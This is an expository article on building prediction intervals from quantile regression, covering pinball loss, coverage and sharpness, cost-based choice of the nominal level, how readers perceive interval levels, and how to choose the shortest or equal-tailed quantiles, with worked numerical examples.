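# Prediction intervals from quantile regression: choosing the level, building the interval, and judging its coverage and sharpness

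## What an interval built from two quantiles is

A prediction interval is a range, computed from existing data, that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, "demand tomorrow will be between 300 and 420, with 90% probability" is a prediction interval, whereas "demand tomorrow will be about 360" is a point forecast. The normal range that a laboratory prints beside a blood-test result is often a prediction interval too, with limits that should include the results of 95% of healthy people.

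Statisticians can build a prediction interval by assuming that outcomes follow a normal distribution and calculating the limits from its formula, or by forecasting the mean and adding a margin on either side. Quantile regression estimates the limits more directly. The analyst fits one curve that only a small share of outcomes should fall below and another that only a small share should exceed, then reports the range between them. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues, 2024) attributes the method's popularity largely to convenience: it adds almost no computation, assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and in a neural network requires little more than a change of loss function.

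A prediction interval is a range for a future observation. People often confuse it with a confidence interval, which is a range for an unknown fixed quantity such as a mean. After ten thousand throws of a fair die, the confidence interval for the mean score is a narrow range around 3.5, and more throws would narrow it further. The prediction interval for the next throw still runs from about 1 to 6, because earlier throws don't make the next one less variable. For n normal observations with a known standard deviation σ, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is the sample average ± 1.96σ/√n, while the 95% prediction interval for the next value is the sample average ± 1.96σ√(1 + 1/n). At n = 100, those margins are about 0.20σ and 1.97σ.

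In regression the same difference appears at every input. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) checks a confidence interval against the value of the regression function, and a prediction interval against the observed response. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2022), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, find an early version of the prediction interval in Fisher's work of 1935, but don't find the term until a 1953 paper by Proschan, who thought "confidence interval" should be used only for population parameters.

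### Quantiles and the loss that finds them

The τ quantile of an outcome Y is the value that Y stays at or below with probability τ. The median is the 0.5 quantile. Where outcomes come in jumps, there may be no value that hits τ exactly, so the formal definition takes the smallest value at which the cumulative distribution function F(y) = P(Y ≤ y) reaches τ:

q_τ = inf{y : F(y) ≥ τ}.

The conditional quantile q_τ(x) is the τ-quantile of the outcome among cases that share the inputs x. For example, the 0.95 conditional quantile of food spending at an income of 500 is the amount that 95% of households with that income do not exceed.

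With a single list of numbers, anyone can find a quantile by sorting. Sorting fails once the inputs vary, since a data set rarely holds two households with exactly the same income, let alone fifty. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, sets out the alternative, which is to treat the quantile as the solution of a minimisation problem. The function to minimise is the expected value of the pinball loss. For an outcome y and an estimate a, the loss is

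ρ_τ(y − a) = τ(y − a) if y ≥ a, and (1 − τ)(a − y) if y < a.

At τ = 0.7, an outcome one unit above the estimate costs 0.7 and an outcome one unit below it costs 0.3. Estimates that are too low are therefore the expensive ones, and the best estimate sits above the median. To see how far above, write the expected loss as two integrals,

E ρ_τ(Y − a) = τ ∫_{a}^{∞} (y − a) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^{a} (a − y) dF(y),

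and differentiate with respect to a. Raising a slightly cuts the cost of every outcome above it at rate τ and adds to the cost of every outcome below it at rate 1 − τ, so the derivative is

−τ(1 − F(a)) + (1 − τ)F(a) = F(a) − τ.

The derivative of the expected pinball loss with respect to the prediction a is F(a) − τ, where F is the outcome's cumulative distribution function. This is negative when F(a) is less than τ and positive when F(a) is greater, so the expected loss falls until a reaches the τ quantile and rises afterwards.

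The same thing happens with a handful of data. Take the values 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20, again at τ = 0.7:

| Estimate | Loss from values above | Loss from values below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 × (2 + 16) = 12.6 | 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 × 14 = 9.8 | 0.3 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 2.7 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.3 × (18 + 17 + 16 + 14) = 19.5 | 19.5 |

Between 4 and 6, three values lie below the estimate and two above, so raising the estimate by one unit changes the total by 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.5. Between 6 and 20, the change is 4 × 0.3 − 0.7 = +0.5. The total is therefore smallest at 6. The definition gives the same answer, because three fifths of the values are at or below 4 and four fifths are at or below 6, making 6 the first value to reach 0.7. Changing the 20 to 200 would leave the estimate at 6 but raise the mean from 7 to 43.

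Quantile regression replaces the single number a with a function of the inputs and minimises the total pinball loss over the training data. The function may be a straight line, a neural network or a collection of decision trees. For a linear model with an intercept, Koenker gives a tight bound. If the model has p coefficients and N of the n observations lie strictly below the fitted line, then τ must lie between N/n and (N + p)/n. (A nearby sentence in the survey reverses the signs; about τn of the residuals are negative.) In the five-value example, N is 3 and p is 1, so the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8, and τ = 0.7 lies between them. The bound applies to the training data and may not hold for new outcomes.

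Boscovich was fitting lines by absolute residuals in the eighteenth century, and asymmetric linear loss goes back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. But as far as Koenker is aware, nobody before the mid-1970s had seen much point in regression quantiles other than the median. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978), usually cited as Koenker and Bassett, extended the minimisation of this loss to every τ in the linear model and worked out the joint large-sample distribution of the estimates. The paper is the origin of quantile regression as people now practise it.

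### From two quantiles to an interval

Let L be the τL quantile of the outcome for some case, and U the τU quantile. If the outcome has a continuous distribution,

P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = F(U) − F(L) = τU − τL.

To contain the outcome with probability 1−α, an interval needs two quantile levels that differ by 1−α, and any such pair works. If the outcome is discrete, the probability can be higher than 1−α but not lower. For example, the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of a fair die roll are 1 and 6, and the interval from 1 to 6 contains every roll.

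The target coverage therefore does not determine the interval, which is the starting point of Pouplin and colleagues' work. (They write α for the coverage itself, so their α = 0.9 is α = 0.1 in most other papers.) Levels 0.05 and 0.95 give 90% coverage, and so do 0.02 and 0.92. For a standard normal outcome, the first pair gives −1.64 to 1.64, a width of 3.29, and the second gives −2.05 to 1.41, a width of 3.46. The usual choice is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves the same probability on each side. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) uses this interval, with levels 0.05 and 0.95. For skewed outcomes, an interval with unequal tails can be narrower.

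The main alternative to an interval built from two quantiles is a band of constant width around a mean forecast. In a common version, the analyst fits a regression for the mean, collects the absolute errors on held-out data, finds a value Q that about 1−α of those errors do not exceed, and reports the forecast ± Q. The band is 2Q wide for every input, and *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) gives this as its reason for using quantile regression instead.

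A classic data set records income and food spending for 235 working-class Belgian households in 1857, and the spread of spending grows with income. *Quantile regression*, a worked example from the statistics library statsmodels, fits a 5% line of 124.88 + 0.343 × income and a 95% line of 64.10 + 0.709 × income. At an income of 500, the interval between these lines runs from about 297 to 419, a width of 122. At 2,000, it runs from about 812 to 1,482, a width of 671.

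A band of constant width cannot suit both the poorer and the richer households. The least-squares line in the same example, 147.48 + 0.485 × income, gives 390 at an income of 500. A band wide enough for the richer households would run from 55 to 725 at that income. A band that suited the poorer households would run from 1,057 to 1,179 at an income of 2,000 and miss a large part of the spending there. A symmetric band around the line would also be centred too high at an income of 500, where the line lies just under the fitted 85% quantile and most households spend less than it predicts.

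Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, compared a constant-width band with an interval from two fitted quantiles on simulated data with a changing spread and some outliers. With a 90% target, the band covered 91.4% of test outcomes with a width of 2.91, and the quantile interval covered 91.06% with an average width of 1.99. They had corrected the quantile interval on held-out data, but the correction barely moved the bounds, so nearly all of the reduction in width came from the quantiles. The reduction would be much smaller on data with an even spread.

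### Coverage and sharpness

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. Marginal coverage averages this probability over all cases, while conditional coverage is the probability for cases with particular inputs, P(L(x) ≤ Y ≤ U(x) | X = x). In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor is right about 95% of patients but could be wrong about every patient under 25, if such patients are rare enough. Conditional coverage rules this out. An interval between the true conditional quantiles has conditional coverage at every x by definition, but one between estimated quantiles may not. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, for continuous inputs, no method can guarantee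 conditional coverage under every possible distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length.

An analyst estimates marginal coverage by computing the empirical coverage, which is the share of test outcomes that fall inside their intervals. A higher share is better only up to the target level, although *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* describes a higher share as more desirable. If intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contain 99%, they are wider than necessary.

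A forecaster can get 90% marginal coverage with useless intervals, by reporting "minus infinity to infinity" for nine cases in ten and a single point for the tenth. Intervals therefore also need to be judged on sharpness, meaning how narrow they are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can compute it without seeing any outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a principle that much of the later literature adopts. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, which for an interval means coverage at the stated rate.

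Their simulation shows why coverage alone is not enough to judge prediction intervals. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, as someone might forecast tomorrow's weather from the historical average. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, so coverage does not distinguish the two. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with a width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

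The climatological interval also has marginal coverage without conditional coverage. It always runs from −2.33 to 2.33, so it contains the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0 but only 63% when μ is 2.

The principle depends heavily on the condition "subject to calibration". Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that satisfy one standard form of calibration on average but have a smaller total variance than the true distributions, so they are sharper than forecasts made with perfect knowledge. Comparing widths is therefore safe only between forecasts that have passed more than a single, overall average check of calibration.

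### Three numbers that go by the name of "level"

Papers on prediction intervals use the word "level" for three different numbers. The nominal level, 1−α, is the share of outcomes the interval is meant to contain, and whoever will use the forecast should choose it. The fitted levels, τL and τU, are the values of τ that the analyst sets in the pinball loss. The empirical coverage is a result that nobody sets directly.

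Tian and colleagues explain that the stated probability, 1−α, is called "nominal" because not every method attains it. They call a method exact if its coverage equals 1−α, conservative if its coverage is at least 1−α, and asymptotically correct if its coverage approaches 1−α as the sample grows. They also warn that some authors, especially in nonparametric statistics, use "exact" to mean conservative.

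If the analyst knew the true quantiles, the interval's long-run coverage would equal τU − τL. Estimation error makes the two differ. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports a simulation with 300 observations and 90 input variables in which outcomes exceeded an upper bound fitted at τ = 0.9 more than twice as often as the intended 10%. One of the paper's remedies keeps the target at 0.9 but uses a different level in the pinball loss, chosen so that coverage on left-out observations comes as close as possible to the target. Tian and colleagues describe an older, related method for parametric models, in which the forecaster replaces the 1−α quantile with a slightly different one to cancel the error from estimating the parameters.

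The quantile levels can also be adjusted to make intervals narrower. Romano and colleagues found that quantile regression forests, which estimate quantiles from many decision trees, often gave intervals that were too wide, so they tuned the levels by cross-validation to shorten them. They call the tuned levels "nominal quantiles", which can be confusing because the nominal level of the interval does not change.

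Suppose an analyst wants a 90% interval, fits quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95, and finds that only 84% of held-out outcomes fall inside. The analyst refits at 0.02 and 0.98 and finds that 90% of outcomes in fresh data fall inside. The result is a 90% interval, even though the fitted levels differ by 0.96.

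## Choosing the nominal level

Most forecasters take the nominal level from convention, usually 90%, 95% or 99%. The convention comes from significance testing, where Ronald Fisher recommended in the 1920s that 5% be the threshold for calling a result significant. *Null hypothesis significance testing*, a tutorial, quotes his reason, which is that the 5% point of a normal distribution lies 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, or nearly 2, and "it is convenient to take this point as a limit". Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, trace the 90% and 95% intervals in political polls, blood tests and academic journals back to Fisher's rule. But the rule was meant for deciding when to doubt a hypothesis, so it doesn't help a shop decide how wide a range of demand to stock for.

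Some forecasters use lower levels. Rinne and Mazzocco say that 80% or less is more common in population forecasting and cognitive testing. Granger (1996), in *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, proposed 50% intervals for economic forecasts. *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals* (Landon and Singpurwalla, 2007) reports that Granger found 95% intervals embarrassingly wide and thought that academics wrote almost exclusively about them, while practical forecasters seemed to prefer 50%. The US National Hurricane Center (2026) draws its storm-track cone from circles that hold about two thirds of the track errors from the past five years. For the 2026 season it announced an experimental cone that uses the 90th percentile instead.

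### A level that follows from a utility function

Landon and Singpurwalla argue that the level should come from a utility function, which states how much each possible result is worth to the person using the forecast. Raising the level widens the interval, which makes it harder to plan around, while lowering it lets more outcomes fall outside. The best level minimizes the expected total loss from both. In *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, Almudevar (2026) similarly argues that different methods give different confidence intervals, but one choice is best once the statistician states precisely what the interval is for.

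Landon and Singpurwalla give the example of a university predicting how many first-year students will return for a second year. A wider interval requires the university to hold more money in reserve, so the example sets the cost of an interval of width d at √d. The university pays a further (x − U)²/40 if the number of returning students, x, exceeds the upper bound U, or (L − x)²/10 if x is below the lower bound L. Small misses therefore cost little, and a shortfall costs four times as much as an excess of the same size.

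A time-series analysis of retention data gave them a normal distribution for x, with a mean of 2,140 and a variance of 396, so the standard deviation is 19.9. They centre the interval on the mean, which leaves only the width to choose. With f as the density of x, the expected total cost is

D(d) = √d + ∫_{2140+d/2}^{∞} (x − 2140 − d/2)²/40 · f(x) dx + ∫_{−∞}^{2140−d/2} (2140 − d/2 − x)²/10 · f(x) dx.

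The minimum, found numerically, is at d = 62. The interval extends 1.56 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 2,109 to 2,171, and its coverage is 88%.

Using a conventional level would have raised this university's expected total only a little, from 8.8 at the best level to 9.2 at 95% or 10.2 at 99%. The total is 12.6 at 50%, so a level that is far too low does more harm here than one that is far too high.

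The best level also depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the standard deviation doubled and the cost functions stayed the same, the best level would rise from 88% to about 96%. This is because the cost of a miss grows with the square of its size, while the cost of width grows only with its square root. Landon and Singpurwalla accept that the level may change from one forecast to the next in order to keep decisions consistent. They also warn that some cost functions have no minimum, or several.

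In practice, the utility function is hard to specify, as Landon and Singpurwalla admit; they chose theirs for illustration. They suggest that this may be why the literature on inventory control has not dealt with the best coverage level, since a shop would need to put a price on its customers' dissatisfaction.

Their interval is symmetric even though their costs are asymmetric. If the two bounds could move separately, the best interval under the same costs would be narrower, running from about 2,105 to 2,162, with 83% coverage and an expected cost of 8.6.

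### Deriving the level from costs per unit

The calculation becomes much simpler if every cost is proportional to a distance. Suppose that each unit of width costs 1, each unit by which the outcome falls below the interval costs kL, and each unit by which it lands above costs kU. The expected cost is

C(L, U) = (U − L) + kL · E[(L − Y)₊] + kU · E[(Y − U)₊],

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Lowering L by a small unit adds 1 to the cost for certain. It saves kL whenever the outcome is below L, which happens with probability F(L). Lowering the bound therefore pays for as long as kL·F(L) is greater than 1. The same reasoning applies to raising U. In derivatives,

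∂C/∂L = −1 + kL·F(L) and ∂C/∂U = 1 − kU·(1 − F(U)),

and setting both to zero gives

F(L) = 1/kL and 1 − F(U) = 1/kU.

The best bounds are quantiles, and the coverage is 1 − 1/kL − 1/kU. For example, if the penalty is 10 per unit of shortfall and 40 per unit of excess, the lower level is 0.10, the upper level is 0.975, and the coverage is 87.5%. The shape of the distribution affects where the bounds lie but not the levels.

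The costs determine both the level and the asymmetry of the interval, so keeping the level but making the tails equal can raise the expected cost. For a standard normal outcome, the interval between the 0.10 and 0.975 quantiles has an expected cost of 4.09, while an equal-tailed interval with the same 87.5% coverage has an expected cost of 4.42. If the tails must be equal, the best coverage under these costs is 92%, with an expected cost of 4.31.

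Each bound follows the newsvendor rule from inventory theory. A seller orders newspapers before knowing the demand. Every unsold copy costs c_o and every missed sale costs c_u, so the best order is the quantile of demand at level c_u/(c_u + c_o). For the upper bound of an interval, each unit of unnecessary width adds a penalty of 1. Each missing unit adds a net penalty of kU − 1, which is the penalty kU for missing it minus the 1 that including it would have added. The rule therefore sets the upper bound at the quantile with level (kU − 1)/kU, which is 39/40, or 0.975, when kU is 40.

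If the penalties for misses are so low that 1/kL + 1/kU reaches 1, the best interval shrinks to a single point. The problem is then an ordinary newsvendor problem, whose solution is the quantile at level kU/(kL + kU). *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* shows that a quantile is the best point forecast if and only if the loss belongs to a family called generalized piecewise linear. Landon and Singpurwalla's squared penalties are outside this family, so the best level under them depends on the standard deviation.

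Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, give the result for equal penalties on both sides. Their intervals are for an unknown parameter, but the calculation is the same for a future value. With a penalty of α per unit of half-width and 1 per unit of miss, the best bounds are the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles. Rescaling so that the penalty is 1 per unit of full width gives kL = kU = 2/α, the same penalty that the interval score uses. Anyone who reports an equal-tailed 95% interval is therefore acting as if a unit of miss is 40 times as bad as a unit of width.

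| Nominal level | Implied cost of a unit of miss | Width for a standard normal outcome | Expected cost if a unit of miss really costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.35 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 10 | 2.56 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 3.29 | 4.1 |
| 95% | 40 | 3.92 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 200 | 5.15 | 5.2 |

A guess within a factor of two of the true cost of a miss is good enough for most purposes, which partly answers the objection that nobody knows the costs well enough. The last column shows that when a miss really costs 20 per unit, a forecaster who thinks it costs 10 pays 8% more than necessary, and one who thinks it costs 40 pays 4% more. A 50% interval costs 77% more than necessary.

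All of this assumes that a large miss is worse than a small one. For some decisions any miss is equally bad, and then the penalties alone no longer determine the level. Rice and colleagues also treat this case, using a loss equal to the width plus a fixed penalty c for any miss. The best choice is to include every value whose density exceeds 1/c. For example, if c = 20 and the outcome is normal, the best interval has 96% coverage when the standard deviation is 1 and 76% when it is 4. When the standard deviation is 8, the density never reaches 1/20, so the best choice is to include nothing. The best coverage therefore falls as the outcome becomes harder to predict. Rice and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "paradoxical", and doubt that a uniform penalty suits most scientific questions, where getting closer to the truth is usually worth something.

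### The statistical price of a high level

A cost calculation with a known distribution leaves out estimation error, which is usually larger for more extreme quantiles. In a sample of n independent observations, the variance of the sample τ quantile is approximately

τ(1−τ)/(n f²),

where f is the density of the outcome at that quantile. The share of the sample that falls below the true quantile varies with a standard deviation of √(τ(1−τ)/n). Dividing by f converts this error in the share into an error in the value, because f is the rate at which the share rises as the value rises. Towards the tail of a normal distribution the numerator shrinks, but f shrinks faster. An exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, and there the effect is much stronger.

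| Nominal level (equal tails) | Upper quantile level | Standard error relative to the median's, normal | Standard error relative to the median's, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 0.975 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 0.995 | 3.9 | 14.1 |

With 400 normal observations, the 0.995 quantile has a standard error of 0.24 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, about 1.0% of outcomes will exceed it instead of 0.5%. At the 0.75 quantile, an estimate one standard error too low raises the share above the bound from 25% to 27%. Extreme quantiles are easier to estimate when the outcome has a uniform distribution, because the density f is constant, but forecasters rarely deal with outcomes that have such sharp limits.

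The formula is also a large-sample approximation. A sample of 100 has, on average, only 0.5 observations above the 0.995 quantile, so a forecaster who wants a 99% interval has to assume a shape for the tail. Lucas, in *What size predictive intervals should we use?*, argues that such assumptions are more likely to fail in the tails, and prefers a well-calibrated 80% interval to a poorly calibrated 95% one. Intervals at high levels are also harder to check because misses are rare. With 200 test cases, a well-calibrated 95% interval should miss about 10 and a well-calibrated 80% interval about 40.

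### The argument over 50% and 95%

In *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals*, Gelman gives three reasons for the lower level. The first is computational stability. When a program approximates a distribution with 1,000 random draws, only about 25 of them lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, compared with 250 for a 50% interval. The second is that 50% intervals are easier to judge intuitively, because half of them should contain the true value. Bob Carpenter, a fellow developer of the statistical software Stan, added that it was hard to know what to do when 4 of 30 cases fell outside their 95% intervals.

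Third, Gelman thinks it is better to give readers a sense of where the values will be than to attempt "an unrealistic near-certainty". But Carpenter called this argument double-edged, because people used to 95% intervals may mistake a 50% interval for one and expect far more coverage than it has.

Stability and easy checking matter to whoever builds the forecast, but they are little help in deciding whether a reader can tolerate being wrong half the time. A 50% interval suits someone for whom each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval is only four times as bad as each unit of interval width. That ratio is low for a hospital planning its beds. One commenter on Gelman's post suggested 95% intervals for decisions and 50% intervals for description. Another replied that no fixed level can settle a decision by itself, since a rocket that could deflect an asteroid is worth launching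 even if it has a 95% chance of failing.

Lucas prefers a level in between. In a normal distribution, a 95% interval is 53% wider than an 80% interval, and Lucas often finds that the additional 15 points of coverage don't justify the extra width. For a patient with a terminal disease, Lucas argues, a 95% survival interval of 1 to 15 years is little help in planning, while from an 80% interval of 3 to 6 years the patient can see that starting a new career may be a waste of time. This example is unusually favorable to the argument because the 95% interval is nearly five times as long as the 80% interval. Such a large difference requires a distribution with a very long tail, which the patient might especially want to know about.

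Lucas also points out that an interval below 50% is odd to report alone, because the outcome probably lies outside it. The outcome is as likely to lie inside a 50% interval as outside it.

### How readers understand the level

Psychologists have partly tested whether readers mistake 50% intervals for 95% intervals. In an experiment by Rinne and Mazzocco, 200 psychology students read about the annual rainfall of four fictitious towns. Each description gave the average and a prediction interval, at a level of 95%, 90%, 75% or 60%. The researchers set the widths so that all four intervals implied the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. For each town, the students then estimated the probability that next year's total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86% for every town.

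The students' estimates were fairly accurate when they were given a 60% or 75% interval and too low when they were given a 90% or 95% interval. The 95% interval stretched 12 inches either side of the average, and a student of average numeracy who saw it put the chance of falling within 6 inches of the average at 58%, when the correct answer was 68%. Halving the probability along with the distance would give 47.5%, and many students reasoned roughly like that. Rinne and Mazzocco fitted three shapes of distribution to each student's answers, and a flat one fitted best for 94 of the 194 usable students at the 95% level, compared with 32 at the 60% level. Students with higher scores on a maths test made smaller errors overall but were more likely to give answers that fitted a flat distribution.

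Rinne and Mazzocco conclude that 75% may be a better convention for describing uncertainty to the public. Their experiment supports moving away from 95% more firmly than it supports choosing 75%. They fitted each shape to only three answers, and the differences in fit were often small. The students had less than 20 seconds for each estimate, and none of the intervals had a level of 50%. The task also tested only one use of an interval, working out the middle of the distribution, whereas a reader who wants to know how bad things could get needs the tails.

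*The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) supports Carpenter's worry more directly. In one experiment, 248 American participants read two forecasts of how far a flood would reach. Geologist A gave a 50% probability to a distance of 4–7 km, and geologist B gave 90% to 2–9 km. The forecasts are compatible, since one normal distribution fits both reasonably well. Participants then learned that the water had come 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group, and rated each geologist from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). B's average rating was 6.06 and A's was 3.17.

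The participants had noticed the stated probabilities, since 87% of them called B the more certain forecaster, but they still marked A down for missing. All four distances lay outside A's interval, so the experiment shows only how people judge a miss. But a well-calibrated 50% interval misses half the time, and a forecaster who publishes one can expect many readers to count those misses as errors.

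If the level isn't stated, readers may take a cautious 95% interval as a sign of ignorance. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues ran five experiments in which 923 participants compared two teams' forecasts of warming or sea-level rise. For example, one team might predict a rise of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the other 2.2 to 5.4 °C, with no probabilities attached. Most participants thought that the wider forecast conveyed more uncertainty. A range that includes another is at least as likely to contain the outcome, but in the experiments that offered an "equal" or middle option, only about 40% of participants chose the wider forecast as more certain to be correct.

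The width of an interval does not seem to make people less willing to use the forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies in which 17,615 participants predicted outcomes such as sports results and deaths from COVID-19. Participants then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a confidence interval. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast when it came with an interval. A forecaster therefore has little reason to choose a low level just to appear confident.

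### Reporting several levels at once

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single level by reporting two or three intervals. Lucas recommends this wherever there is room, and a commenter on Gelman's post likes plots that draw a thick bar for a 50% or 66% interval on top of a thin one for 95%. Readers then see both the likely range and the tails. *At Home on the Range?* (2015), which describes three studies of how people interpret a numerical range, found substantial variation in the distributions they imagined behind it, and a second interval leaves less of the distribution to guesswork.

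Publishing intervals at several levels also helps when readers have different costs. Suppose a forecaster publishes equal-tailed intervals at 80% and 95%, whose bounds are the 0.025, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.975 quantiles. A reader for whom a shortfall costs 10 per unit and an excess costs 40 can combine the lower bound of the 80% interval with the upper bound of the 95% interval to get exactly the 87.5% interval needed for those costs. A single 90% interval would not provide these bounds. Readers need to know that the published intervals have equal tails, because the nominal level alone doesn't determine which quantiles the bounds are.

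A second interval gives readers more to take in, and they still have to decide which interval to act on. It also may not stop them from treating the narrower one as a failed prediction. In the flood experiment by Teigen and colleagues, participants saw the 50% and 90% forecasts side by side. However, the two forecasts came from different geologists, and people might be more forgiving of one forecaster who gave both.

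The Bank of England's well-known fan chart shows several levels as widening shaded bands around a central path for inflation or growth. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and said it should eliminate the chart, according to the news report *Bank of England must fix forecasts and technology*. He objected, among other things, that the public paid the charts little attention and that the Bank could communicate most of their content more directly. These objections suggest that a display of many levels may be more than a general audience will use, though they were not objections to reporting uncertainty.

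Each extra level gives the forecaster two more quantiles to estimate and another coverage rate to check. Good coverage at 50% does not guarantee good coverage at 95%, where the estimates are noisier and fewer observations fall outside the interval. Quantile curves fitted separately can also cross, which puts part of the 80% interval outside the 95% interval. A forecaster who serves a single reader and knows that reader's costs can avoid the extra work by fitting only the two quantiles those costs require.

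## Choosing which two quantiles to use

An analyst who has settled on a nominal level of 90% must still decide how to divide the other 10% between outcomes below the interval and outcomes above it. If β is the share below, the interval runs from the β quantile to the β+1−α quantile, and β can take any value from 0 to α. With Q(τ) as the τ quantile of the outcome, the width of the interval is

W(β) = Q(β+1−α) − Q(β).

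For a 90% interval, setting the lower quantile level β to 0.02 makes the upper level 0.92. Setting β to 0 makes the lower bound the smallest value the outcome can take, so every miss falls above the interval.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) compares three kinds of interval. The equal-tailed interval, the usual choice, sets β to α/2. The shortest interval is the narrowest one that contains the outcome with probability at least 1−α. For a continuous outcome, it uses the β that minimizes W(β). The modal interval is the interval of a fixed length that is most likely to contain the outcome. A courier who promises customers a two-hour delivery window needs a modal interval, because the courier can change only when the window starts.

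A modal interval is also the shortest interval with the same coverage. For example, if the most likely two-hour window contains the delivery with probability 90%, it is the shortest 90% interval. But modal intervals have the same length for every forecast, so when a forecast is more uncertain, the interval's coverage falls and its length doesn't change.

Whole-number outcomes can have several equal-tailed intervals at the same level. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At a level of 80%, both 0 and 1 qualify as the 0.1 quantile, and both 2 and 3 qualify as the 0.9 quantile. The four possible intervals have coverage between 80% and 100%. Taking the smallest qualifying value for each quantile gives 0 to 2, with 90% coverage, although 1 to 2 already has the required 80%.

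### The condition for the shortest interval

Suppose that the density f has a single peak, and that the analyst raises β by a small amount ε. Both bounds move up. The lower bound L has to pass over ε of probability, which takes a distance of ε/f(L), because the density is the amount of probability per unit of length. The upper bound U moves by ε/f(U). The rate at which the width changes is therefore

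W′(β) = 1/f(U) − 1/f(L).

As both quantile levels rise by the same amount, the interval narrows while the density is lower at the lower endpoint L than at the upper endpoint U, and widens once it is higher. The interval is shortest where the two densities are equal, f(L) = f(U). *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals* (Liu, Gelman and Zheng, 2013) derives this condition for summaries of Bayesian distributions, and *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) derives it for forecasts. If the density has a single peak, it is then higher at every value inside the interval than at any value outside, so replacing part of the interval with outside values cannot shorten it without reducing coverage.

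If the distribution is also symmetric, points of equal density lie at equal distances from the centre, so the shortest interval is the equal-tailed one. A uniform distribution has the same density across its range, so every β gives the same width.

Some densities are highest at the lower end of their range and fall from there, so no two bounds have equal density and W(β) is smallest at β = 0. For example, if a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, while its equal-tailed interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00. The equal-tailed interval is wider and leaves out the values with the highest density. Liu and colleagues "strongly prefer" the shortest interval in such cases.

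When the distribution has two peaks, several pairs of bounds can have equal density, and some of them give an interval wider than its neighbours, so the analyst has to compare widths to find the shortest. The shortest interval can also change abruptly. Suppose that 92% of outcomes come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and 8% from one centred on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The shortest 90% interval surrounds the larger peak and is 4.6 wide. If the smaller group grows to 11%, the larger group has only 89% of outcomes, so the shortest interval has to cross the gap between the peaks and is 11.4 wide. The equal-tailed interval crosses the gap in both cases, and its width changes only from 11.3 to 11.7.

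If the two groups are equally common, the narrowest single interval containing 90% of outcomes is 12.6 wide, but most of that width is a gap where outcomes are rare. Two separate pieces, from −1.64 to 1.64 and from 8.36 to 11.64, also contain 90% of outcomes and have a total length of only 6.6. Askanazi and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of insisting on a single interval. Two quantiles define only one interval, so no choice of levels can describe both pieces.

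### A skewed outcome and a symmetric one

An outcome is log-normal if its logarithm has a normal distribution. In the standard case, the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outcome has a median of 1 and a long upper tail. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from e^(−1.645) to e^(1.645), or 0.19 to 5.18.

This interval is far from meeting the equal-density condition, with a density of 0.53 at its lower bound and 0.02 at its upper bound. Reducing both quantile levels by 0.001 would lower the upper bound by about 0.05 and the lower bound by only 0.002.

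To find the shortest interval, write a for ln L and b for ln U. The log of the density at y is −ln y − (ln y)²/2, plus a constant, so equal density at the two bounds means that

a + a²/2 = b + b²/2, and therefore a + b = −2.

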